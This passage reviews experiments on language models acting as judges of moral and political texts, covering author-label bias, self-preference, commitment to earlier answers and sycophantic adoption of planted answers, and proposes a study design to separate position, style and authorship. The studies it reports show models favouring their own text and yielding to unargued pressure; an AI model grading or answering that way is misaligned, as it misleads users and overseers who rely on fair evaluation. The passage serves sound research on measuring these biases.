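Scores changed most when the judge treated a statement's position as unlikely for the author given in the label. DeepSeek gave 85% agreement to a Grok-written statement supporting Taiwan's independence when it was attributed to "a person", and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok gave 95% agreement to a statement supporting universal public healthcare when it was attributed to "a person", and 0% when it was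 attributed to "a person from the USA", because the statement did not match the American system.

Germani and Spitale describe the first pattern as an anti-Chinese bias, but they attribute it to expectations about what people from a country believe. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) similarly interprets these cases as a response to how well a position fits its source. On this reading, a label's effect depends on the position it is attached to, so the same name can lower the score of one position without changing the score of another.

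This may also explain what happened under DeepSeek's own name. DeepSeek's agreement with another of Grok's statements supporting Taiwan's independence was 50% without a source and 0% when the label named DeepSeek as the author. DeepSeek's explanation was that the statement contradicted the One-China policy. The label described DeepSeek as "a LLM from China", so the model may have responded to the country rather than to its supposed authorship. But it may also have compared the statement with what DeepSeek would be expected to say, in which case the label made it stricter towards a position that was not its own.

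That second possibility matters for moral essays. Suppose a judge would help the stranger, and a researcher falsely tells it that it wrote the essay for keeping the promise. The label could raise the score because the essay is supposedly the judge's own, or lower it because the judge would not have argued for that side. The story experiment could not have produced this conflict, since none of the selections took a position.

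Germani and Spitale did not measure each judge's position separately from its ratings, so their averages mix statements that agree with the judge's position with statements that don't. Sorting their data could partly fill this gap, because each judge had written 50 statements on every topic about what it considered the right position, and these could be grouped by the side they take. On most topics, though, the four models would probably be on the same side.

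### What labels on moral essays could show

A label study on moral verdicts could add the judge's own answer, given in a separate conversation, to the regression:

score = β₀ + β_L · label + β_P · agrees + β_LP · (label × agrees)

The variable label is 1 for "you wrote this" and 0 for "another language model wrote this", and agrees is 1 if the essay takes the judge's position. If the essays for the two sides are equally good, β_P is the agreement effect for essays attributed to another model. The new coefficient, β_LP, measures how much more the "you wrote this" label raises the score of an essay on the judge's side than of one on the other side.

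Leaving this term out could hide a large effect. Suppose the label "you wrote this" adds 0.4 points to the score of the essay for helping the stranger and subtracts 0.4 points from the score of the essay for keeping the promise. Averaging the two effects would give zero, even though the label widened the gap between the positions by 0.8 points. In the regression, β_L would be −0.4 and β_LP would be 0.8.

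If β_LP were zero and β_L positive, the label would raise both essays' scores equally, without adding to any preference the judge has for its own position. The judge could still favour that position in practice, because most of the text it writes, and so most of the text that gets the bonus, would support it. This could happen whenever software asks a model to grade its own draft and tells it who wrote it.

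The fixed pool could also be used here, with one-sentence reasons for helping the stranger and for keeping the promise in place of story constraints. Each model could pick the reasons it found strongest, so its selections would favour a side but not be written in any model's style. A tester could check whether judges favour their own selections when these are unlabelled, and whether adding the words "your own selection" changes the score by the same amount on both sides.

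## Whether an earlier moral answer binds the next one

A commitment effect is the influence of a visible earlier answer on a later one. To measure it, researchers need to know what the model would have said without seeing its first answer, which they can find out by deleting that answer from the conversation. Psychologists can't make the same comparison with people, who remember what they just said.

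### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran and colleagues made this comparison in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, mainly with the model Gemma 3 12B. Gemma chose between two possible latitudes for a city, a question with no moral content, and then had to choose again. The second prompt either showed its first answer or put "xx" in its place. It also gave the supposed answer and accuracy of another language model. The researchers had invented this other model, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

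Averaged across every kind of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it was shown its first answer and in 32.5% when it was not. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% with the first answer shown and 85.0% without it. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma never changed a first answer it was shown. Showing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this gave Gemma no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they were shown their first answers.

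The hidden condition is needed because a model's answers vary at random. If a model advises breaking the promise 70% of the time, two of its answers will differ 42% of the time even when nothing has persuaded it. Comparing the shown and hidden conditions accounts for this variation.

The researchers also checked whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it could do perfectly, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own correct ones, so its answers still depended on the question.

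Gemma no longer stuck to the visible answer when the researchers attributed it to a different language model of similar size. It departed from that answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A latitude question has a correct answer, and the researchers chose questions that Gemma would get right about three quarters of the time. They suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that led to it. If Gemma once chose 25.3 degrees, it presumably had some reason to. It is less clear what an earlier moral answer would stand in for, since the facts about the promise and the stranger are all in the question. Gemma's first answer was also a single letter, whereas moral advice usually comes with reasons, and those might persuade a model on a second reading no matter who wrote them.

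### Planting a moral answer

In a related experiment, Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas on subjects such as punishment, privacy and the allocation of hospital beds. In their worked example, the question is whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent significant harm to others. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers recorded the probability of each answer.

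They then asked again and planted an answer that the model had not favoured. One version of the prompt read "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." The other versions attributed the 3 to the user or to another AI assistant. The researchers counted a planted answer as adopted if it became more probable than the model's original favourite. When a model adopted one, they presented the dilemma again with an argument for the original favourite and checked whether the model still preferred the planted answer.

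The first three columns of figures show how often each model adopted the planted answer, by supposed source. The last column shows how many adopted answers each model kept after the counterargument, across all the planting methods the researchers tried.

| Model | "Your" answer | The user's answer | Another AI's answer | Survived the counterargument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0% | 44.1% | 17.2% | 26% |
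| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2% | 60.8% | 48.8% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 61.2% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.2% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.2% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20.3% | 14.1% | 10.3% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 40.7% | 12.8% | 13.9% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.2% | 12.2% | 6.8% | 47% |

Every model adopted "its own" answer more often than another AI's, so the effect found with city latitudes also appears with moral questions. The difference ranges from 74 percentage points in GPT-4o to 5 in GPT-5.4. Wang and Koch describe the first three models as older and the other five as newer, and suggest that efforts to make models less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) have weakened the effect. The grouping does not strictly follow release order, since Phi-4 came out before DeepSeek-V3.2.

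Small changes of wording also mattered. On 20 of the dilemmas, the researchers tested prompts containing "your", "Note that", both or neither. GPT-4o adopted 10.8% of the planted answers with neither phrase, 13.3% with "Note that" alone, 24.2% with "your" alone and 80.6% with both. For Qwen3.7 Max, "your" alone raised the rate from 10.0% to 35.8%, while either phrase made little difference to the two GPT-5.4 models. Wang and Koch attribute the effect to "your". That holds for the four models taken together, but GPT-4o reached its very high rate only with both phrases, so a single prompt is a poor basis for judging how strongly a model sticks to its past answers.

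A planted answer also differs from a real one. Kumaran and colleagues put the first answer in the model's own turn of the conversation, where it would normally be. Here there was no earlier turn, and the user falsely claimed that the model had already answered. A model that adopts few planted answers may discount what users tell it about its earlier answers, and it might still keep an answer that it really gave. The prompt could still influence the newer models. GPT-5.4 adopted the planted answer in 84.8% of cases when the prompt read "Consider position 3 on the scale and evaluate it carefully".

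### What survives a counterargument

Depending on the model, between 26% and 86% of adopted answers stayed the same after the counterargument. Wang and Koch take this as a sign of path dependence, meaning that a model defends a position it did not originally prefer because it committed to that position a round earlier.

The experiment does not establish this, because the model never saw that it had committed to an answer. The counterargument came in a separate conversation, which left out the model's first-stage reply but repeated the line about the previous answer. That line had led the model to adopt the answer in the first stage, and it could have had the same effect again, with the counterargument working against it.

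A cleaner test would use the same counterargument in two versions of the conversation, one with the model's reply and one with that reply deleted. If the model kept more of the planted answers when it could see that it had endorsed them, the endorsement itself would be making it less likely to change them.

GPT-4o kept about 24% of the answers it had adopted, regardless of which of the three sources had supposedly given them. But it had adopted far more of the answers planted as its own, so about 22% of all those answers survived both stages, compared with about 4% of those planted as another AI's. The two groups of adopted answers are also hard to compare, because the few that GPT-4o took from another AI were probably ones it already found fairly plausible, which should have made them easier to keep.

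In another experiment, Wang and Koch reminded the models of their real answers and argued for a different position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often moved two steps from its original position but almost never four or more. Every argument came with the reminder, so this resistance could come from the moral view itself or from seeing the earlier answer.

### How one answer affects a different question

An earlier answer might also influence how a model answers new questions. For instance, a model that advised breaking the promise might be more likely to say that the friend has no right to complain.

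Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied this kind of spillover in 22 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, or weights. The conversation began with a question such as "Is chess a sport?", followed by a Yes or No that Armstrong had placed in the model's own turn. The model then answered a different question about the same thing, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. The two versions of each conversation were identical except for the one word, so any difference in the second answer had to come from it. Armstrong calls the difference the coupling:

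Coupling = L(after a first answer of Yes) − L(after a first answer of No)

Here L is the log-odds of answering Yes to the second question, ln(P(Yes)/P(No)). If the probability of Yes is 80% after a first Yes and 60% after a first No, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and the coupling is their difference, 0.98. The coupling is positive when a second Yes is more likely after a first Yes than after a first No, and negative when it is less likely.

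In 21 of the 22 models, switching the first answer changed the probability of Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the remaining model, the small Qwen3 0.6B, the probability changed by 71 points.

Armstrong then looked for the cause inside the models. As a model reads a text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each word, and each layer of the network updates the list. For each question, Armstrong took the list for the first answer when that answer was Yes and subtracted the list when it was No. The difference is called the "commitment direction" for that question, because adding it to the model's internal record of having said No turns that into a record of having said Yes.

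The directions for different questions were similar, and the more similar they were for two questions, the more positive the coupling between those questions tended to be, with rank correlations from 0.43 to 0.85. Averaging over many questions gave one shared direction per model. When Armstrong removed this direction from the layers where later words pick up the earlier answer, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. In the models trained to follow instructions, removing a random direction left at least 75%.

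"Commitment" may be too strong a name for this direction, which is only the difference between having said Yes and having said No. Removing it also changed the models' answers to some questions asked with no earlier answer to be consistent with. In a version of the procedure designed to limit such damage, Qwen3 1.7B still reversed 40% of these answers and Qwen3 4B 34%. Armstrong concludes that the direction carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. The first answer was always in the model's own turn, so the study can't show whether a Yes from the user would have had the same effect. On city latitudes, that comparison showed that it mattered whether the earlier answer was the model's own.

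The effect did not shrink consistently with model size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average change was 14 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters, 9 at 7 billion and 12 at 72 billion. In larger models, the effect depended less on a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The ten most influential heads accounted for the whole effect in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28% and 40% of it in the two largest.

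Instruction tuning had a clearer influence on the direction in which the first answer shifted the second. Armstrong compared three models before and after tuning. In Mistral 7B, the first answer shifted the second in the same direction in 93% of question pairs before tuning and 48% after. The share fell from 74% to 52% in Qwen3 4B and from 63% to 44% in Qwen2.5 7B.

An earlier answer can push the next one in the opposite direction and still be consistent with it. Someone who says that most CEOs are overpaid might also deny that most of them care about the public good. But in a later version of Qwen3 4B, the share of pairs with a positive coupling rose from 12% under the study's main instructions, which told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey, to 81% when it was told to answer as a helpful assistant. The questions were the same, so their meaning cannot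 explain the reversal. Most of Armstrong's results therefore describe how a model keeps up a role, which may differ from how it treats advice it gives as itself.

Very little of the material was moral or political. Three of the four question sets were about activities, foods and animals. The fourth was about 30 social groups, including politicians, police officers, landlords and union leaders, and asked whether most members of each group were honest, trustworthy, competent, respected, overpaid or concerned for the public good. These questions are close to politics, but they concern what people are like, not what anyone should do. Armstrong's main results pool all four sets, so they do not show whether the effect differed for the social groups.

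### Standing by a verdict in a debate

In the experiments so far, either the researchers chose the earlier answer or the model picked it from a short list. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) let models form their own moral verdicts, explain them and then defend them against each other. The researchers had them judge 1,000 disputed cases from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

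In one format, two models gave their verdicts at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. Both were instructed to prioritise reaching the correct verdict and not to change their minds merely to agree.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen report how often each model revised its verdict as a share of all 1,000 dilemmas. This understates how often the models revised their verdicts after disagreeing, because in more than half of the dilemmas they agreed at once and had nothing to revise. The last column of the table divides the reported figures by the share of dilemmas on which the two models initially disagreed.

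| Model | Opponent | Revised, out of all dilemmas | Revised, out of initial disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6% | 1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 83% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.3% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 | 41.2% | 89% |

GPT-4.1 hardly ever changed its verdict here, but it behaved very differently when the models took turns. When Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed straight away in nearly 90% of the debates. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, Claude agreed straight away in only about 40%. When neither could see the other's verdict, they had agreed in 66.1% of cases. GPT-4.1 thus readily followed Claude before giving its own verdict but hardly ever did so afterwards, which is the pattern a commitment effect would produce.

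The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the debates. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a verdict were 8.3 times as high if it had given the same verdict in the previous round, compared with 4.4 times for Claude and 2.8 times for Gemini. The researchers call this effect inertia. If another model had already given a verdict in the same round, the odds of choosing that verdict were 9.2 times as high for GPT-4.1 and 5.2 times as high for Gemini, but almost unchanged for Claude.

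### Other reasons for not changing a verdict

A model can show this inertia without being attached to its own words, because it may have reached the same verdict anyway. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each model on the dilemmas three more times without an opponent. GPT-4.1's opening verdicts in the debates matched these separate runs in 85% to 87% of cases, Claude's in 71% to 78% and Gemini's in 53% to 54%. GPT-4.1, which revised its verdicts least in the debates, was therefore also the most consistent when it could not see an earlier answer.

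The statistical model accounts for each language model's general tendency to give each verdict, and for how strongly each dilemma leads all the models towards each verdict, but not for one model's settled view of a particular dilemma. If GPT-4.1 always judges that a certain writer did nothing wrong, while the other models always blame the writer, the statistical model counts GPT-4.1's repeated verdict as inertia.

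But steady views probably do not explain everything. The separate runs can serve as a rough version of the hidden condition, because GPT-4.1 could not see its debate verdict in them. Its verdict differed in 13% to 15% of cases. In the debates, where it could see its verdict and an opponent was arguing against it, it changed its verdict in only 9% of disagreements with Claude and 1% of those with Gemini. Since one would expect more variation on the disputed dilemmas, this suggests that the earlier text made GPT-4.1 less likely to change its verdict. The comparison is not exact, because the separate runs used different instructions.

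GPT-4.1 may have stood by its verdict because of the reasons it had given. By the second round, it could reread its own explanation, and if the explanation was good, standing by it would be sensible. A researcher could test this by repeating the control from the latitude experiment, giving GPT-4.1 the same verdict and explanation but attributing them to another model. If GPT-4.1 defended them just as firmly, the explanation itself would account for its persistence. If it gave way more often, seeing the answer as its own would also play a part.

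Support from others can also keep a model from changing its answer. In Wang and Koch's third experiment, a model gave its view of a dilemma and then heard from three copies of itself whose positions the researchers had assigned. When all three opposed it, GPT-5.4's confidence in its original answer ended below 50% in 60.2% of cases. When one of the three agreed with it, this happened in 18.6% of cases. The model could see its own earlier answer in both cases, so the copy that agreed must have made the difference.

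Frequent revision does not rule out a commitment effect either. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma still gave up a visible answer in 39.2% of cases, but it gave up a hidden answer in 85.0%. Claude and Gemini revised most of their disputed verdicts, but they might have revised even more if they had not been able to see their earlier verdicts. Testing this would require a version of the debate that hides a model's earlier turns.

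Holding on to a moral answer also doesn't show that a model has good grounds for it. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without giving any reasons. On factual questions, this pressure corrected 40.2% of the wrong answers but overturned only 31.8% of the right ones, so the models were somewhat selective. On moral questions, they moved towards the benchmark's answer and away from it at nearly the same rate (36.8% and 37.1%). Even when a model had given its moral answer a probability above 90%, pressure away from the benchmark overturned it 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.3% for factual answers.

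The comparison between the two directions is weaker than it looks because, before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing between two options would achieve. If the benchmark's labels had so little to do with how the models understood the questions, pressure towards a label and pressure away from it would have similar effects. Even so, many moral answers changed under pressure that contained no argument.

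### Repeating a position and grading it more highly

All of these studies measured what a model answered next. A judge scores a text instead, and an earlier answer could affect a model's next answer without affecting its scores, or the reverse. A model might repeat that the man should break his promise but still give the opposing essay the higher mark because it is better argued. Or it might abandon its advice after a good objection but still mark down essays that disagree with its first answer.

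The confidence ratings in the latitude experiment, which rose when Gemma could see its first answer, come closest to a grade. But they measured Gemma's estimate of the probability that its chosen option was correct, and a judge can be confident in a conclusion while rating a particular argument for it poorly. The debating models received each other's full explanations, but the researchers never asked for scores of them.

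The show-or-hide method would need only a small change to measure this. A researcher could ask a judge what the man should do, then have it grade two essays by other writers solely on the quality of their arguments, once with its earlier answer visible and once with it masked. Suppose the essay for helping the stranger leads by one point when the answer is masked and by two when it is visible. The first point would come from agreement, quality or style, and the second from the visible answer. Assigning the earlier answer at random would be more informative, though, because a judge's real answers will nearly always match its existing position.

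## A study that would separate position, style and authorship

None of the experiments so far varied an essay's position, its style and its named author together on moral questions. A single study could do this by combining methods that researchers have already used separately. It would take about eight models, each serving as both writer and judge, and follow five steps:

1. Find dilemmas on which each model holds a stable position, and others on which its answers split.
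2. Write essays that cross position with style, and match them for the quality of their arguments.
3. Label the position that each essay takes.
4. Have the models grade the essays in fresh conversations.
5. Repeat the grading with author labels and with randomly assigned earlier answers.

### Finding positions that a model holds

A language model acting as a judge can favour its own position only if it has one, and a single answer is weak evidence that it does. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 conflicts from a Reddit forum. They then retold the stories or changed the instructions, and counted how often the verdict changed.

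| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (three runs did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as an irrelevant detail | 7.5% |
| Added hints of guilt or innocence | 10.8% |
| Story told from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt, which precedes the conversation | 22.5% |
| No list of verdicts to choose from | 55.0% |

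Repeating a question reveals only a small part of the instability in a model's verdicts, and light rewording reveals little more. In 37.9% of the conflicts, verdicts stayed the same after small edits but changed with the point of view. A tester should put each dilemma to a model in at least five versions: as written, lightly reworded, told from the point of view of the man involved, with reasons requested before the answer, and with the instructions in the system prompt.

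Fifteen runs of the original version should be enough to tell a firm position from a tendency. If a model would help the stranger in 70% of its answers, five runs, the number Carro and colleagues used before they tried rewording, would all agree about 17% of the time. At least 14 of 15 runs would agree only 3.5% of the time. A model that gives the same answer 95% of the time would reach that 14-run threshold 83% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used 15 runs to measure how much a model's answers varied, and found that verdicts were roughly twice as likely to change after a rewrite when the answers had varied a lot. The other four versions need only about five runs each, to check that the most common answer stays the same.

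The form of the question matters too. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas and found that yes-or-no answers partly reflect the answer words and the order in which they appear. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly drawn to the word "no", whichever action that word rejected. A tester can avoid this by asking what the man should do and letting the model answer freely. When Huang did so, judges from two model families recorded the decisions and agreed on 99.3% of them. Huang also had the models rate each action's acceptability from 0 to 1, using many scales and wordings. For the promise, the result would be:

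θ = acceptability of helping the stranger − acceptability of keeping the promise

This number runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly a model holds its position. Its median correlation with the models' free answers was 0.87.

The tester also needs a second set of dilemmas on which a model's answers divide fairly evenly. The judge has no settled position to favour on these, so if it still prefers one side's essays, those essays may be better argued. Conflicts in which nobody did wrong are good candidates. When the models had at first blamed no one, 54.0% of verdicts changed after a rewrite, compared with 8.9% when they had blamed only the other person. For some models, the promise and the stranger may well belong in this set.

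The Reddit conflicts are useful because the study needs judges that disagree, and any two models agreed on only 63% to 77% of them. For political questions, a tester could use the 239 policy statements in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), which come with paraphrases and versions that reverse the meaning. A model with a settled view should give the same answer to the paraphrases and the opposite answer to the reversed versions.

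### Writing the essays

People first outline each side of a dilemma, giving both sides the same number of reasons. Every model then turns both outlines into essays. Each judge therefore reads essays in its own style and in the other models' styles, while the arguments stay much the same. As in the crossed matrix, a model that writes well raises the scores on both sides of the comparison.

Starting from outlines is safer than asking a model to reword a finished essay, because rewording can change the essay's position. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The revisions tended to make the essays more favourable to the cars, and some changed a student's conclusion even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student wrote that the advantages did not outweigh the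 drawbacks, and Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison.

A model could also distort an outline, so readers who do not know the study's purpose should check that each essay gives every reason in its outline and recommends the action as firmly as the outline does.

People then rate how well each essay argues for its conclusion, and the tester keeps the dilemmas on which both sides get nearly equal ratings. The raters should include people who would keep the promise and people who would help the stranger, with equal weight given to each group. Suppose people add half a point to essays they agree with, and 80% of the raters would help. A simple average then adds 0.4 points to the helping essays and 0.1 to the promise essays, which gives the helping essays a 0.3-point advantage. With equal weights, both sides gain 0.25 points and neither has an advantage.

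Each essay needs several raters. In a study by Awuni and colleagues, two researchers compared 400 pairs of answers and reached the same verdict on only 266, even though the answers were not about disputed moral questions.

### Labelling the positions

Someone also has to confirm which side each essay takes. If one model does this, its own view may affect the labels, so the tester should use several models with different leanings.

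*PoliticsBench* shows why even that may not be enough. It used three judges chosen by their scores in earlier tests: Grok 4.1 was furthest right, GPT-4.1-mini furthest left, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the centre. The three agreed closely, with kappa values of 0.84 to 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1). On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), they gave a left-leaning control text an average of 50.1, a right-leaning one −62.3 and a balanced one 15.5.

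The scoring scheme may explain much of that last figure. The judges rated each text on ten traits, and the scheme counts "nuanced pragmatism" towards the left and "moral certainty" towards the right. A text that carefully weighs both sides will score high on pragmatism and low on certainty. If it scored 18 out of 20 on pragmatism and 4 on certainty, these two traits alone would place it 13 points to the left. Judges of any leaning would make the same error, so agreement between them would not reveal it.

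For moral essays, the labellers would only need to say whether each essay recommends helping the stranger, keeping the promise, or neither. They should include models that gave opposite answers to the dilemma itself, not just models with different politics. They should also label some control texts written by people, including balanced texts and pairs in which the two actions are swapped. If the labellers class a balanced text as favouring one side, the tester can revise the question before relying on their labels.

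### Grading the essays

Each judge scores every essay from 1 to 7 in a separate conversation, with no other essays, earlier answers or author's name. *AMEL* (2026) found that the messages accumulated in a conversation shifted later judgments by 0.17 standard deviations on average. Judges are told to score only how well the essay argues for its conclusion, whichever action it recommends.

The judges also compare the essays in pairs and see each pair in both orders. In the panel that Awuni and colleagues studied, swapping the order reversed the choice in 55.4% of pairs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates that an evaluation with unbalanced order has a bias 1.23 times as large as the median effect it is meant to detect.

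The study needs both choices and scores because they have different weaknesses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features of a text sway choices more than scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini's scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 on average. When it had to choose between them, it still picked winners, but often a different one on another run. But *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that judges disagreed with one another far less over choices than over scores on a general scale. A preference for the judge's own position would be most convincing if it appeared in both choices and scores.

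### Splitting the judge's lead

Suppose the judge would help the stranger and gives these average scores out of 7. The scores here and in the later examples are invented.

| Position of the essay | Judge's own style | Other style |
|---|---|---|
| Help the stranger (same as the judge's) | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Keep the promise (opposed) | 4.7 | 4.4 |

A tester who compared only the judge's own essay for helping with a rival's essay for the promise would see a gap of 5.6 − 4.4 = 1.2 points. The other two scores make it possible to split this gap:

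Position = [(5.6 − 4.7) + (5.3 − 4.4)] / 2 = 0.9

Style = [(5.6 − 5.3) + (4.7 − 4.4)] / 2 = 0.3

The two parts add up to the raw gap whatever the four scores are, so the sum does not confirm that the split makes sense. The tester should also check whether the judge gives its own style the same bonus on both sides. Here it gives 0.3 points on each. If it gave 0.7 points on the helping side and 0.3 on the other, the average of 0.5 would hide that the judge rewarded its own style more when it agreed with the conclusion.

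### Training a twin with the opposite position

The 0.9 points for position may still include a shared lean, or a strength in the case for helping that the human raters missed. The tester could compare the judge with another model that would keep the promise, but the two models would also differ in many other ways. A better comparison is a twin, a copy of the same model that the tester trains to hold the opposite position. The experiment with an invented person showed that such training can change a model's grades.

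Suppose the twin would keep the promise but still scores the helping essays 0.3 points higher than the promise essays. The calculation for two judges that disagree then gives:

Shared lean or better argument = (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6

The judge's own position = (0.9 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.3

For the original judge, the two parts add up to 0.9. The twin's own position counts against helping, so its total is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The original gap of 1.2 points therefore consists of 0.6 from a shared lean or a better argument, 0.3 from style, and 0.3 from the judge's own position.

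This calculation assumes that the twin opposes helping as strongly as the original supports it, but training may only weaken the original view. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), which trained models on statements from party manifestos, warns that a model can become much less left-leaning without becoming right-leaning. The tester can allow for this by measuring θ for both models:

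Effect of position per unit of θ = (0.9 − 0.3) / (θ of original − θ of twin)

If θ is 1 for the original and −1 for the twin, the result is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3, as before. If the training left the twin undecided, with a θ of 0, the result is 0.6 / 1 = 0.6. The judge's own position would then account for 0.6 of the 0.9 points, and the simpler calculation would have underestimated its contribution by half.

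Training can also change much more than the intended position. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 left-leaning or right-leaning answers to economics questions. The model's answers moved in the same direction on subjects the training data did not cover, including criminal justice and the environment. Even training on balanced answers to the same questions moved the model somewhat to the right. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training on opinions about sports teams changed a model's political answers, perhaps simply because the model had learned to express opinions.

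The tester should therefore train two twins, one to help the stranger and one to keep the promise, and compare them. Both should learn from the same questions, with answers of the same length and tone, so that any general effect of training cancels out. The answers should be bare verdicts on similar dilemmas, because training on whole essays would also make each twin more familiar with the wording of one side's arguments. Adding ordinary assistant conversations to the training data may limit how far the shift spreads to other subjects. When Graham and colleagues mixed such conversations with political training data in equal amounts, the left-trained model kept about half of its shift, and the right-trained one still showed a clear shift on only two of ten subjects.

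Putting examples in the prompt would make a twin with less compute than training. Graham and colleagues found that five examples reproduced most of the shift on economics and much less of it elsewhere, and a shift that narrow would suit this study. But the examples would stay in the conversation as a record of answers the model had supposedly given, so a commitment effect could produce the same scores. A trained twin can grade in a fresh conversation, without that record.

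### Adding author labels and earlier answers

The 0.3 points for style may include an authorship effect, since a judge might recognise its own essays without a label. The tester therefore repeats the grading with each essay labelled "you wrote this essay" or "another language model wrote this essay", and makes each label false half the time. If the judge still gives its own essays an extra 0.3 points when every essay carries the second label, style is the likelier cause. If the same essay scores higher under the first label, the judge is responding to what it has read about the author, as happened with the story constraints of Chae and colleagues. The tester can then use the regression for labelled essays to check whether the label adds more points for essays on the judge's own side.

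The last condition puts an earlier answer in the model's own turn of the conversation. A random draw decides whether this answer recommends helping the stranger or keeping the promise, and a version that hides it provides the baseline. Suppose the helping essays lead by 0.5 points after the answer "help" and by 0.1 after the answer "keep". The commitment effect is half the difference:

Commitment = (0.5 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.2

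The judge's existing view cannot explain these 0.2 points, because the draw did not depend on that view. Dilemmas on which a model's answers split are especially useful here, because the model will have given both answers during the first step. The tester can then use real answers instead of planting one that the model would never give. Another version could attribute the answer to another model, as in the experiment with city latitudes.

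The tester should report the stable and the split dilemmas separately. Huang found that the form of a question changed a model's answers most when the model was close to undecided, and hardly at all when it had a firm view. Labels and earlier answers could also have most of their effect on the split dilemmas. If so, an average over both sets would depend mainly on how many of each the tester had included.

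### How many models, dilemmas and repeats

Adding models does more for precision than adding trials. Żatuchin gives the standard error of self-preference in a crossed experiment:

Standard error = √[(σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1)]

Here k is the number of models, n is the number of trials for each combination of writer and judge, and p is the typical share of trials in which a judge picks the model-written text. The term σ is variation specific to one combination, such as one judge's tendency to pick one writer's prose. Adding trials reduces only the part that contains n, while adding models reduces the whole expression.

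The table gives Żatuchin's estimates of the chance of detecting a self-preference of 5 percentage points when σ is 0.037 and p is 0.7. The number of combinations is k², which gives the totals in the third column.

| Models | Trials per combination | Total trials | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5,000 | 66% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 75,000 | 85% |
| 8 | 200 | 12,800 | 86% |
| 10 | 200 | 20,000 | 92% |

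So eight models do as well as five models given almost six times as many trials. These figures are for choices between texts, so a tester would need a pilot study to measure the corresponding variation in essay scores.

For a similar reason, adding new dilemmas improves precision more than repeating the same ones. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) studied whether models respond differently to a request that follows a larger one. For Claude Opus 5, a single run of 60 different requests gave a margin of error of 12.9 percentage points, and ten runs of each reduced it to 8.6. Ten runs of only 10 requests gave a margin of 19.4 points, even though they took 100 queries rather than 60. Huang treated each dilemma as one observation, so 1.35 million queries counted as at most 18 observations.

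As a rough guide, suppose the part of the score that depends on the judge's own position has a standard deviation of one point between dilemmas. To detect an average effect of 0.3 points with 80% probability at the 5% significance level, the tester would need about (2.8 × 1 / 0.3)² = 87 dilemmas. Stability checks might remove half the candidates, as they did for Carro and colleagues, so it would be sensible to start with about 200. Two or three gradings of each essay should then be enough.

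Human ratings would probably cost the most. Eight writers each arguing both sides of 87 dilemmas would produce 1,392 essays, and six raters for each essay would mean 8,352 ratings.

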